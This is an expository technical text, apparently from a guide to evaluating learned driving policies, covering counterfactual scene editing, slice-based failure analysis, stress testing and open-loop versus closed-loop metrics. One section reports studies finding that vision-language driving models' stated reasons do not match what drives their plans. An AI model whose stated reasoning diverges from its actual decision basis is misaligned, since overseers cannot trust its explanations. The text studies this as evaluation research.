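More recordings only make the policy a closer copy of the selected drives. They can't remove a habit that all the drivers share or supply the crashes that the selection leaves out. The Waymo study could not have detected a copied habit, because it counted a drive as a failure if the car collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. A policy that had learned to speed from its drivers could pass, while one that kept to the limit might fail for falling behind.

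## Detecting bias by changing what the policy sees

The policy that braked only when a dashboard light came on did well on recorded drives because the light and the braking occurred together in the recordings. To test whether the policy depends on the light, a tester needs a scene where the light doesn't match the need to brake, such as a pedestrian in the road with the light off, and can then check whether the policy still brakes. The same method works for any suspected cue, as long as the tester can change that cue and little else.

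### The procedure

1. Choose a recorded or simulated scene and save the policy's output.
2. Write down what a correct driver should do after the planned change. This can be "the same as before" or a direction, such as "slow down".
3. Change one feature of the scene.
4. Run the policy again from the same moment.
5. Compare the two outputs with the expected response.
6. Repeat this over many scenes that contain the feature.

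Suppose a tester takes 100 daytime scenes in which the policy passes a cyclist and re-renders them at night. The gap between the car and the cyclist should stay the same. If it shrinks by 35 centimetres on average, and the changes have a standard deviation of 50 centimetres, the standard error is 50/√100 = 5 centimetres, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Because the tester compares each scene with its own night version, differences between roads and cyclists cancel out. If the policy's output is partly random, the tester should also run the unedited scenes twice to see how much the gap changes when the scene stays the same.

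### Editing a list of objects

Camera images are hard to edit convincingly. To remove a traffic cone, a tester has to fill in the road behind it in every frame, and the policy may react to traces of the edit. If the policy then drives badly, it could have misread the image or planned badly.

*PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) avoids both problems with a policy for the CARLA simulator that receives a list of objects instead of images. Each entry gives an object's class, speed, position, size and orientation, so researchers can move a van by changing only its coordinates. The policy also receives the route, the speed limit and a coarse map of nearby roads.

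The policy outputs a path to steer along and eight positions for the next two seconds. The spacing between the positions sets the speed. It learned from about 500,000 samples of driving by PDM-Lite, a rule-based program with exact knowledge of the scene. Training takes about six hours on two ordinary graphics cards.

Gerstenecker and colleagues first checked that the policy drives well, since a weak policy would mostly fail for trivial reasons. On Longest6 v2, a benchmark with fairly simple traffic, the policy's Driving Score was 74.7 and the expert's was 73. On CARLA's much harder validation routes, the policy scored 28.6 and the expert 61.6 on a version of the score adjusted for long routes.

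### What the edits revealed

In one scene, a construction site blocked the car's lane and the policy correctly planned a path around it. When the researchers moved the site to the opposite lane, the policy planned the same kind of swerve, although its own lane was now clear. It also swerved when the site was at the right-hand edge of the lane. When they left the warning sign in the lane but removed the cones behind it, the policy didn't react to the sign. It had learned to swerve when it detected cones, wherever they were. Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute this to the recordings, where obstacles vary so little that the policy never had to identify which part of the road was blocked.

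Moving the car closer to the site exposed another fault. The policy planned a good lane change from a moderate distance, but from close up its planned lane change wasn't steep enough, so the path ran into the obstacle. The expert changes lanes in almost the same way every time, and the policy had apparently memorised that manoeuvre.

The policy also sometimes grazed obstacles while passing them. The expert uses the same steering controller without this problem, so the cause must be the policy's planned path. The expert passes very close to obstacles, so even a small error in copying it can cause a collision.

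The car's own rotation was also a cue to go. The researchers tested this in four scenes where the car should wait because there is an obstacle ahead and oncoming traffic. They rotated the car step by step, as if it had started to pull out. At about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to that of normal driving, even though the traffic was still coming. The expert only pulls out when the road is free, and the dataset contains only successful drives, so a rotated car in the recordings can always go. A policy with this shortcut will continue overtaking even if another car appears. Training on slightly shifted and rotated positions weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

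In another CARLA scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of the test car. The researchers took one such scene and varied the distance between the two cars. As the distance shrank to about 6 metres, the policy planned to drive more slowly, as it should. Below 6 metres, it planned to drive at 36 km/h, which would take it straight into the other car.

This happens because the policy learned to brake before the parked car moves. Its plan covers the next two seconds, and it can recognize the scenario from how CARLA arranges the parked cars. CARLA times the parked car's exit by the test car's speed, so braking early delays the exit. The test car then gets closer to a still-parked car than in any of the recordings, and the policy resumes normal driving.

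The researchers also changed the speed limit in a scene with a pedestrian crossing the road. As the limit rose from 50 to 100 and then 120 km/h, the policy planned to stop closer to the pedestrian. The policy doesn't receive the car's speed, so it seems to infer the speed from the limit. A faster car does need more room to stop. If it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs 16 metres from 50 km/h and 93 metres from 120 km/h. But if the car is driving slowly on a fast road, this inference could make it brake too little, or even speed up to match the braking pattern in the recordings.

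The policy showed two more faults without any editing of its input. After a collision, it often kept accelerating and hit something else, because the recordings contain no crashes. In CARLA this can raise the score, since the car may get free and complete more of its route. The policy also repeatedly hit roadside fences when oncoming cars strayed into its lane. The expert takes the fences into account, but they are not in the policy's object list.

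### How far these findings reach

Most of these tests used only one or a few scenes, so they show that a fault exists but not how often it causes a crash. The links between the faults and the training data are also mostly inferred. Gerstenecker and colleagues leave it to later work to change the recordings, retrain the policy and see whether the faults disappear. The best direct evidence is for rotation, where varying the training positions weakened the shortcut.

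The policy also has perfect information about the objects it receives. A camera policy could misjudge where the cones are or use cues that the object list leaves out. Gerstenecker and colleagues expect most of the findings to apply to camera policies in CARLA, because the faults come from the expert and the recordings. That is plausible, but it is less clear whether the findings apply to policies trained on public roads, where human drivers don't all change lanes in the same way and parked cars aren't triggered to pull out.

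A follow-up measures the effect of such changes on whole drives. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, created 200 short CARLA routes with 17 new classes of scenario. *BLUE* (2026), a paper on driving models that use language, explains that the routes form 100 pairs. Both routes in a pair have the same road, starting positions, traffic and goal, but one has something unfamiliar, such as an animal crossing or a completely blocked road. The result is the relative change in score:

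100 × (score on the changed route − score on the standard route) / score on the standard route

A drop from 80 to 60 is a change of −25 per cent. Tests of seven recent driving models showed strong shortcut learning and a lack of fallback behaviour when the usual response didn't work. *Fail2Drive* also provides an expert program, with access to full scene information, to check that new scenarios can be solved, so an impossible task can't explain a model's failure.

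### Deleting other road users

Researchers can edit real recordings in a similar way once software has turned them into lists of road users. Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) did this with Waymo's public motion dataset in *Causal Agents*. Five people watched each 20-second scene and marked every road user that influenced the Waymo car's driving. To avoid deleting anything that mattered, the researchers treated a road user as *causal* if at least one person had marked it. On average, only 13 per cent of road users in a scene were causal.

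They then deleted all the others and ran several models again to predict the Waymo car's path. The deletions should not affect the correct path. Each model makes six predictions, and its error is the average distance between the recorded path and the closest prediction. The table shows three models trained to predict only the Waymo car's path.

| Model | Error before (m) | Error after (m) | Average size of the change (m) |
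|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 | 0.395 | 0.141 |
| SceneTransformer | 0.250 | 0.265 | 0.067 |
| Wayformer | 0.393 | 0.406 | 0.101 |

The average error rose by only 3 to 6 per cent. This hides much of the effect, because MultiPath++ came closer to the recorded path in 43 per cent of scenes, and these improvements offset many of the increases in other scenes. The last column shows the size of the change regardless of direction, which was 25 to 38 per cent of the original error across six model versions. It measures how much the predictions depend on road users that shouldn't matter, not how much the error rose.

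In most scenes, the model's prediction changed by less than 10 centimetres, but in a few it changed by more than a metre, and in some of those by as much as 8 metres. In one scene, the model no longer predicted the right turn the car had made.

The models responded more to the road users that people had marked as causal. Deleting these changed the error by an average of 0.145 metres, compared with 0.051 metres for deleting the same number of other road users. Deleting all the others changed it by 0.131 metres, mainly because there are so many of them.

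Some of the worst predictions after deletion didn't follow the road layout, although the models had a detailed map. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that the models partly use other cars to infer where the road is. That explanation fits Jeon and colleagues' finding that their policies left the road more often when the other cars were gone. But *Causal Agents* tested only predictions, so it doesn't show whether a car would have left its lane.

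Dividing road users into those that matter and those that don't also misses some cases. Removing a pedestrian who waits at the kerb and never steps out wouldn't change the recorded path, yet a careful policy may be right to slow down. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses three categories. Something is *active* if removing it over the previous two seconds would change the car's speed, acceleration or heading now. It is *dormant* if it could become active within half a second, as the waiting pedestrian could. Anything else is a *distractor*. Reacting to a distractor is stronger evidence of bias than reacting to something dormant.

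### Taking away the car's own motion

A tester can check whether a trained policy relies on the car's own speed or past movement by blanking out that input and running the policy again. However, the training data may not have included any examples with a missing input. Retraining the policy without the input avoids this problem, as in the Grand Theft Auto V comparison described earlier.

In early experiments, Gerstenecker and colleagues gave their policy the car's current speed as an input. The policy drove worse overall, which they attributed to causal confusion, so they removed that input. Without it, the policy began using the speed limit as a substitute, and in the parked-car scenario it can't detect whether its own car has already stopped.

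A third test keeps the car's motion and removes almost everything else. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (Oh and Lee, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which planners performed competitively using only the car's own state and a navigation command. Suppose a car on a straight road is travelling at 10 metres per second and brakes gently at 0.5 metres per second squared. A planner that assumes constant speed will be off by 2.25 metres after three seconds, and by 0.95 metres on average over the six half-second points that some tests use. It can get a respectable score without detecting why the car is braking.

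Such results show that a test is too easy to pass without looking at the road, but they don't show that a planner with cameras ignores its cameras. Gerstenecker and colleagues found something similar when they retrained their policy without the road map. Its Driving Score on the Bench2Drive benchmark was 93.3 without the map and 92.4 with it, a difference well within the variation between training runs. They kept the map anyway, because a policy that knows nothing about the road layout is unlikely to cope with realistic traffic.

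### Do the stated reasons match the plan?

*Vision-language models* take images and text and produce text. Some driving versions also plan a path, so they can output a reason for braking along with the plan to brake. A tester can find causal confusion by reading that reason only if the stated cause is what actually changes the model's decision.

Oh and Lee studied models that, before choosing an action, reason about what might have happened. After describing an accident, for example, the model writes what would have happened if the pedestrian had obeyed the signal. They trained five models with and without this *counterfactual reasoning*, using dashcam videos of accidents and normal driving. The models chose whether to stop, slow down or keep speed.

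For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the model with the largest shift, counterfactual reasoning raised accuracy from 22 to 46 per cent on videos where the car should stop, but lowered it from 59 to 45 per cent on videos where the car should keep its speed. Overall accuracy on the test's mix of videos fell from about 45 to 43 per cent, while always keeping speed would have scored 50 per cent. The model became more cautious but no better at recognising when caution was needed. In a separate test on normal driving videos, it chose to stop or slow down 69 per cent of the time with counterfactual reasoning and 25 per cent without it. The shift remained after reinforcement learning.

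Oh and Lee then hid parts of the video before the collision. If a model's decision depends on the cause of the accident, hiding that cause should change the decision more often than hiding something else. The table averages their results over all 16 trained versions of the five models.

| What they hid | Share of decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| The object that caused the accident | 43.8% |
| An irrelevant object | 43.5% |
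| Random background | 43.8% |

The models changed their decisions about as often when random background was hidden as when the cause was hidden, whether or not they used counterfactual reasoning. People changed theirs most often when the cause was hidden. The models' results are strong evidence that their written reasons don't identify what their decisions depend on. The high rate for background could also mean that the decisions were unstable to begin with, so a tester needs to know how often they change when nothing is hidden.

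Alarming words alone don't explain why writing about accidents shifts the models towards stopping or slowing down. Oh and Lee tested this by adding text to normal driving videos. With counterfactual reasoning, Qwen2.5-VL-3B chose to stop or slow down in 72 per cent of cases with text about hazards and 79 per cent with harmless text.

Chembu and colleagues compared models' answers with the paths they plan. They asked ten driving models and three general ones 7,285 questions about the causes of the car's behaviour. The best model answered 70.6 per cent correctly, while guessing would give 45.8 per cent. Four models did worse than guessing, though answers in an unreadable format counted as wrong.

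Models that answered questions more accurately did not plan noticeably better paths. The correlation between accuracy and path error was −0.1, where a strongly negative value would mean that more accurate models tend to plan better paths. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. The result shows that good answers don't guarantee good paths, but it is too imprecise to show that the two are unrelated.

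A more direct test gave the models a changed premise, such as a red light instead of a green one, and asked for a new path. Orion's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7 per cent of cases, and RecogDrive's in 89 per cent. WiseAD did best, with a meaningful change in the right direction in 49 per cent. The new premise was only in the text, though, while the camera images still showed the original scene. A planner that gives camera images more weight than text would also keep its path, and on the road that might be the safer choice.

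Chembu and colleagues also replaced the models' written reasoning with texts that called for contradictory actions. The path planned by Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA model, never changed, and OpenREAD's stayed the same whenever it had images. For these models, the written reasoning doesn't seem to influence the plan. The test used a single scene, so it shows only that this can happen.

Training for driving seems to make the answers worse. Four of the driving models each share a base with one of the general models, and they scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower than that model. Chembu and colleagues attribute the drops to the training rewards, because the largest drops came with rewards that tied a model's reasoning to recorded paths. Four pairs that may also differ in other ways can't establish this, but it would be easy to test.

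### When a change in output is evidence of bias

An edited scene may be unlike anything in the training data. Deleting every road user that people didn't mark removes about 87 per cent of the total, so a busy street can end up almost empty. A model may then fail because the scene is unfamiliar, even if it never relied on the deleted cars. Roelofs and colleagues found that models trained with some parked cars randomly deleted were less sensitive to the test. This result fits both explanations, because such training reduces reliance on parked cars and also makes emptier scenes familiar.

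A control edit helps separate the effect of removing a particular cue from the effect of editing the image at all. Deleting the same number of causal and non-causal road users keeps the edits the same size, and hiding random background shows how a model reacts to a masked patch. If the edit that should matter has no more effect than the control, the test provides no evidence that the model uses the right cue.

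Changing one feature can also change another. Rotating the car by 15 degrees changes the relative position of everything around it, and removing a row of parked cars may remove the clearest cue to where the lane ends. To separate the effects of two suspected cues, a tester can change each one alone and then both together. For the construction site, this requires four scenes: one with the sign and the cones, one with only the sign, one with only the cones, and one with neither.

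An edited scene needs a new label for the correct response. When the tester deletes a car that the driver was braking for, the recorded path no longer shows what a good driver would do. After such deletions, MultiPath++'s predictions came closer to the recorded path in 42.7 per cent of scenes, but this does not show whether the new predictions were right. In a simulator, the tester can run the expert again in the edited scene, but the new labels also copy the expert's habits, such as passing obstacles too closely.

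Chembu and colleagues used language models and planning software to create reference paths for their changed scenes. They rejected 177 of 1,177 for colliding or leaving the road, but a path can pass both checks and still be poor driving. Many tests don't need an exact path, only the expected direction of change, such as the car going slower when the light is red.

Labels for what matters in a scene are uncertain too. In the Waymo scenes, 24 per cent of the causal road users were marked by only one of the five people. For *CausalDriveBench*, a language model first labelled the scenes, and human reviewers corrected 46 per cent of them. An independent annotator later disagreed with only 3 of 365 answers in the finished benchmark, so many of its questions may be about fairly clear cases. Oh and Lee also used machine-made labels, and 86 of the 100 videos audited were usable. Wrong action labels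 affect their masking test less, because it compares each model's decision with its own earlier one, but the test still depends on correctly identifying the cause of the accident.

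## Detecting bias by comparing results across situations

A tester can look for unsuspected biases by sorting results from unedited scenes into *slices* and comparing their failure rates. A slice is a subset of driving situations that share a describable feature, such as night-time crossings. Unlike editing a scene, this method doesn't require the tester to suspect a particular cue beforehand, but some slices will look bad by chance alone.

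### How an average hides a failure

Suppose a policy encounters pedestrians 10,000 times and passes 40 of them too closely, a failure rate of 0.4 per cent. Unlit roads account for 200 of the encounters and 12 of the failures.

| | Encounters | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlit roads | 200 | 12 | 6% |
| Everywhere else | 9,800 | 28 | 0.29% |
| Total | 10,000 | 40 | 0.4% |

The policy fails 21 times as often on unlit roads, but the average barely reflects it. An update that doubled the failures on unlit roads and halved them everywhere else would look like an improvement, because the total would fall from 40 to 38.

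The 6 per cent comes from only 200 encounters, so it needs an interval. For a failure rate p in n encounters, the Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. With p = 0.06 and n = 200, it runs from 3.5 to 10.2 per cent. Even the lower end is far above 0.29 per cent. The formula assumes that the encounters are independent, though. If all 12 failures happened at one junction on one wet evening, they are closer to a single observation, and the tester should compare junctions or drives instead.

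Automatic emergency braking, a driver aid rather than a driving policy, is an example from real roads. According to Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025), braking systems that detect pedestrians reduce pedestrian crashes by 27 per cent on average but have a negligible effect on dark roads. Most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night.

### False alarms from many comparisons

Most testers look at more than one slice. Two levels of light, three kinds of weather, four types of road, five types of road user and four manoeuvres give 480 combinations. If a tester checks 500 slices at the 5 per cent level and the policy has no bias, about 500 × 0.05 = 25 slices will look significantly worse than average by chance.

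The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. With 500 slices, a slice is flagged only if its *p-value* is at most 0.0001. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this bad if the slice is no worse than average. In a slice of 200 encounters, with an average failure rate of 0.4 per cent, three failures are enough to flag the slice without the correction, and seven are needed with it. The 12 failures on unlit roads are still enough, since chance would produce that many less than once in a billion such slices.

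The correction also hides real biases. A slice with a true failure rate of 2 per cent, five times the average, has a 76 per cent chance of reaching three failures in 200 encounters but only an 11 per cent chance of reaching seven. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict. It sorts the 500 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times 0.0001, and flags the slice it belongs to and all those before it. If the tests are independent, on average at most 5 per cent of the flagged slices are false alarms. But driving slices often overlap, so several failures involving cyclists on one rainy night can raise the failure rates for night, rain and cyclists together.

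The most convincing check is to collect new data for the flagged slices and test them again. Of 25 false alarms, only about one would pass a second test at the 5 per cent level. New data also gives a fairer estimate of the failure rate, because the worst of 500 unbiased slices would typically have four or five failures in 200 encounters, suggesting a rate five or six times the true one. The tester has to define each slice before seeing the new data, because changing "night" to "after 10 pm" afterwards would be another round of searching.

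A slice can also look fine because it contains few encounters. If 10,000 encounters spread evenly over 480 combinations, each gets about 21. A slice with no failures in 21 encounters could still have a true failure rate of up to 13 per cent.

### Letting an algorithm find the slices

Testers usually define slices by conditions already in the log, such as the hour, the weather or the type of road. Anyone can reproduce these slices, and testers can choose them before seeing any results. But the log is unlikely to have a label for more specific groups, such as people pushing a bicycle in front of a shiny van. *Slice discovery* algorithms look for these unlabeled groups automatically.

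*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes one of them, which works on models that assign each input to a class, such as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian".

1. A network trained on images and captions, such as CLIP, turns each test image into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Similar images get similar embeddings, and a matching network does the same for phrases.
2. The algorithm sorts the images into groups that look alike and have similar labels and predictions, for example pedestrians whom the model mostly misses.
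3. It averages the embeddings in each group, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding fits the remainder best. For missed pedestrians in wheelchairs, subtracting the average pedestrian should leave something close to "wheelchair".

For the second step, the algorithm fits a mixture model. The contribution of group j to the likelihood of an image with embedding z, true label y and predicted label ŷ is

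P(j) · P(z | j) · P(y | j)^γ · P(ŷ | j)^γ

The setting γ controls how much weight the algorithm gives to errors relative to appearance when it groups images. At zero, the algorithm uses appearance only. A very high value would put all missed pedestrians together, whatever they looked like. Such a group has a high error rate but gives an engineer nothing to fix. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) makes the same point about random collections of misclassified images, which are unlikely to have anything in common.

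To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 cases with known weak slices. In some, a type of example was rare in training. In others, its labels were often wrong, or the correct answer was correlated with something irrelevant. Domino found 36 per cent of the known slices, while earlier methods found at most 23 per cent. In the cases with everyday images, the first phrase it chose to describe a slice was the correct name or a synonym 35 to 41 per cent of the time, depending on the type of error.

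Domino missed nearly two thirds of the errors, even though each test case contained one. The cases came from everyday photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings, and none involved driving. For irrelevant correlations, which resemble the causal confusion in driving policies, a simple baseline that sorted images by true and predicted label did better than Domino's mixture model on everyday images. A driving policy outputs a path, so a tester would have to label each path as a success or a failure before using Domino.

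Using the tested model's own internal features as the embedding, instead of CLIP, lowered the share of correct examples among the top ten in a slice by nearly 15 percentage points on everyday images. This may be because a model that never learned to recognise wheelchairs won't separate them from other objects in its features.

Later methods are meant to get closer to the cause of errors. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) groups errors influenced by the same training examples, then lists the examples that pushed the model towards the wrong answer. An engineer still has to work out which feature of those examples caused the errors. *HiBug2* (2025) is also meant to predict errors that don't appear in the test data. All of these methods search many possible groups, so their findings need confirmation on fresh data as much as findings from a hand-made list of 500 slices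 do.

### Pedestrian detection by age, skin tone and light

The best-known slice comparison in this field is *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets. Annotators labelled pedestrians by apparent age and gender, and one dataset already had labels for skin tone. The team counted only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and had little or nothing in front of them. The table gives the average share of pedestrians that the eight detectors missed.

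| Group | Day | Night | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% | 23.8% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% | 43.9% |
| Men | 17.2% | 33.2% | 20.3% |
| Women | 17.3% | 36.6% | 21.5% |
| Lighter skin | 27.3% | 47.2% | 30.2% |
| Darker skin | 27.2% | 44.0% | 29.7% |

The age gap is the clearest result. All eight detectors missed significantly more children than adults, and so did 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. The gap was 22 percentage points in daytime images and 25 at night. The overall gap of 20 points understates the problem because about 26 per cent of the adults but only 12 per cent of the children appeared in night images, where both groups are harder to detect. The night-time figure for children is fairly uncertain because the published percentages imply that it rests on just 71 children.

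Much of the age gap may be due to size. Children fill a smaller part of the image, and the pedestrians that all the detectors missed were also small. Comparing children with adults of the same height in the image would help separate age from size. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a later test of eight detection methods by pose and occlusion, includes an analysis of this kind. If size explained the whole gap, the detectors would still miss more children, but the remedy might be a higher-resolution camera instead of more training images of children.

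Li and colleagues also reduced the number of adults in the test images to as little as a fifth, and the age gap remained. This rules out the test set's proportions as the explanation. It doesn't show whether more children in the training data would help, because the detectors stayed the same.

The results for skin tone changed between versions of the study. When King's College London announced the first version, it reported that detection was just over 7.5 per cent more accurate for lighter-skinned pedestrians. In the later version, the average difference is 0.4 points in the opposite direction, but the results vary by detector. All four general object detectors missed more lighter-skinned people, while three of the four specialised pedestrian detectors missed more darker-skinned people.

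Three of these skin tone differences, all in general detectors, were significant at the 5 per cent level. Li and colleagues describe no correction for multiple tests. Their main table contains 24 comparisons, so a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value of about 0.002. The published rates and counts imply p-values of about 0.0003, 0.004 and 0.011, so only the first, for RetinaNet, would pass. RetinaNet missed 8.3 per cent of lighter-skinned pedestrians and 4.4 per cent of darker-skinned pedestrians.

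*Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a model that did better on darker skin tones by every measure except its confidence in correct detections. The researchers left skin tone out of another comparison because each skin tone category contained only one person, which made it impossible to separate the effect of skin tone from that of height or clothing.

Significance tests can mislead when a slice of the data is small, as the rain results from Li and colleagues show. The average age gap was no smaller in rain, at 21.6 points compared with 21.3 in dry weather. Li and colleagues suggest that rain may reduce bias, because three of the four specialised detectors no longer had a significant gap in wet weather. But the rainy images seem to contain only about 20 children, which is too few to make gaps of 12 to 30 points reliably significant.

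Newer tests of complete braking systems are closer to real driving. Safety+Health describes an IIHS test in which three 2023 vehicles drove towards a dummy at 25 mph, with and without street lighting. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) concludes that clothes that make people more visible to human drivers may hide them from these systems. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that cars avoided the dummy in 60 per cent of night-time tests in 2025, up from none in 2019. The effect of high-visibility clothing ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, so an average across cars would conceal both extremes.

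### From a missed detection to a driving error

Each detector got one image at a time, while a car gets many images per second and may also have radar or lidar, so a miss rate of 44 per cent for children does not mean that a car would hit 44 per cent of them. The chance of missing a child in all of ten frames is somewhere between 44 per cent and about one in 4,000, which is the chance if misses in successive frames are independent (0.44¹⁰). Misses are not independent, because a small child in shadow is hard to detect in every frame.

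The scoring rule also counts some useful detections as misses. It requires the overlap between the detector's box and the correct box to be more than half of the total area the two boxes cover. A box twice as wide as the child fails this test but might still make the car brake. Many learned policies don't have a separate pedestrian detector.

Even a policy that detects all pedestrians equally well could treat them unequally if it learned from human drivers, who yield more readily to some pedestrians than to others. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) tests for this by examining language models' decisions to yield instead of their ability to detect. It focuses on yielding because earlier studies had found racial and gender bias in human drivers' decisions, and it concludes that the models can inherit such biases.

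A test of the driving policy has to measure what the car does, such as when it brakes and how much room it leaves. Detection rates can help explain any differences. If the car brakes later for children than for adults and the detector also finds children later, detection is a likely cause. If the detector finds both at the same distance, the fault is probably in planning.

### Searching for rare failures

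Some slices are so rare that a log may contain no examples of them. Simulation can create them, but random scenarios mostly produce uneventful drives. *Adaptive stress testing* trains a second program to find scenarios that lead to failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) applied the method to an aircraft collision avoidance system, looking for the most likely ways two aircraft could nearly collide. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended it to cars.

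In a driving test, the program controls the surroundings, such as how a pedestrian walks and how noisy the sensors are. At every step, its reward is the logarithm of the probability of the events it chose, and it loses a large number of points if the drive ends without a failure. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the best strategy is to produce the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. For example, a crash that needs three independent events, each with a probability of 1 in 10, scores ln(1/1,000) = −6.9. A crash that needs one event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 scores −9.2, so the first crash gets the higher score.

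Lee also describes a version that looks for failures that occur in one system but not another. This is useful for software updates because it can find situations that the old policy handled and the new one doesn't.

The program's reward is itself a proxy for what the tester wants. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, point out that the method tends to find crashes that no driver could have avoided and to repeat the same type of crash. If a pedestrian leaps in front of the car, the program gets a high score, but the tester learns nothing about the policy. When they added knowledge about driving to the search, it found a larger and more varied set of failures.

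### Estimating how often rare failures happen

Adaptive stress testing finds failures but does not measure how common they are. *Importance sampling* can measure this. The tester makes dangerous situations more frequent than in reality, then weights each result to correct for the difference. If situation x occurs with frequency p(x) in reality and q(x) in the test, its weight is p(x)/q(x). The estimated failure rate over N simulated encounters is the sum of the weights of the failures, divided by N.

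Suppose another car cuts in sharply in 1 of every 1,000 real encounters, and the tester makes this happen in half of the simulated ones. Each encounter with a sharp cut-in then gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and every other encounter gets 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. If 1,000 simulated encounters produce 50 crashes, all after cut-ins, the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or 1 in 10,000 encounters. At the real cut-in rate, the tester would have needed about 500,000 encounters to observe 50 crashes.

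The method works badly if the tester oversamples the wrong dangerous situation. Suppose the policy also crashes in 1 of every 2,000 encounters without a cut-in. These crashes are five times as common as those after cut-ins, but 500 simulated encounters would most likely contain none. If one did occur, its weight of 1.998 would raise the estimate about twentyfold. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) calls the choice of q the critical part and discusses methods that cover every separate region of dangerous situations. The tester's assumptions about real frequencies must also be right. If cut-ins are twice as common as assumed, the crashes they cause are also twice as common as estimated.

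Feng and colleagues (*Nature*, 2023) trained the surrounding traffic to create dangerous situations over whole drives. Most moments of a drive are irrelevant to safety and obscure the few that matter, so their method, *dense reinforcement learning*, removes the irrelevant ones from the training data and connects the rest. They then use weights to correct the resulting crash rate for the added danger.

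*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) builds on dense reinforcement learning to generate adaptive test environments. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites such work as evidence that learning can expose failures. It proposes using a map of risk around the car as a training signal, because crashes provide a signal less often. Like the near-miss measures described earlier, such a map is only a proxy for crash risk.

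### Whether open-loop errors predict closed-loop driving

Slice comparisons take far fewer resources with recorded drives, so it matters whether open-loop results predict how the policy drives. The evidence has been mixed for years. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) describes an experiment by Codevilla and others with 45 models, in which even the best open-loop measures only loosely predicted closed-loop performance.

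*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten et al., 2025) has the largest recent comparison, covering 83 planners. A planner's average distance from the recorded path was almost uncorrelated with its closed-loop score in the nuPlan simulator. A score based on checking the planned path for collisions, lane departures and similar faults had a correlation of 0.83 with the closed-loop score.

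Cao and colleagues raised this to 0.89 with a method they call *pseudo-simulation*. The planner first plans four seconds from a recorded scene. Before the test, software has already rendered what the cameras would show from other positions around the human driver's endpoint, up to 2 metres to either side. The planner then plans again from these positions. The result from a position x counts in proportion to

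e^(−d²/2σ²)

where d is the distance from x to the place where the first plan ended. With the default σ² of 0.1 and distances in metres, a position half a metre away has a weight of 0.29 before rescaling, and one a metre away has a weight of 0.007. This tests whether the planner can recover from its own small errors without a full simulation.

The improvement is useful but modest, and the 83 planners are mostly variants of five basic designs, so they provide less evidence than 83 independent designs would. The closed-loop score also came from a simulator that gave the planners exact information about their surroundings. The pseudo-simulation score does not count a violation if the human driver committed it in the same scene. This avoids penalising sensible exceptions, such as crossing a line to pass an obstacle, but it also fails to penalise a policy for copying a bad habit.

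Studies comparing versions of a single planner differ on how well open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving. In their scaling study, Baniodeh and colleagues found that open-loop errors fell along with simulated failures, and concluded that open-loop performance can be a good proxy. *iPad* (2025) compares 20 saved training stages for each of two versions of one planner. Better open-loop scores for progress went with better closed-loop driving, but better scores for avoiding collisions went with worse driving. The paper suggests this is because the recorded traffic in the open-loop test doesn't react. The results may also differ because one study looks at larger models and the other at later training stages, and an open-loop score that tracks the effect of one may not track the effect of the other.

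Across eight planners of different designs, Wang and colleagues found that the open-loop progress mark had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the closed-loop Driving Score, compared with 0.45 for the collision mark. These figures are rough because the sample is small, and the collision marks differed little between planners, all falling between 97.8 and 99.5. The Driving Score also depends heavily on finishing the route, so an open-loop measure can predict it well and still be a poor guide to safety.

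Open-loop tests may be better at identifying very weak planners than at choosing between good ones. *DriveE2E* (2025) compared five planners, and AD-MLP did worst in both open-loop and closed-loop tests. VAD had the smallest open-loop error, but UniAD performed best in closed-loop tests.

### What a disagreement reveals

The limits of open-loop tests described earlier don't explain every disagreement. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that closed-loop results also depend on the simulator, on chance, and on the controller that turns a path into steering and braking. Wang and colleagues put the variation between runs of the same model at about 5 points of Driving Score, so a small disagreement may be due to chance.

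A large disagreement between test results within one slice can help locate a fault. Suppose a policy's plans for passing night-time cyclists match the recordings closely, but it passes too close when it drives in simulation. It may be drifting into positions that the recordings don't contain, or relying on the human driver's earlier movements as a cue. To tell which, the tester can restart the simulation at several points before the pass, with the car back on the human's path. If the policy passes safely from a late restart but not from an early one, small errors are probably building up. If even a late restart fails, the tester can blank out the car's past movement in the policy's input or check the controller.

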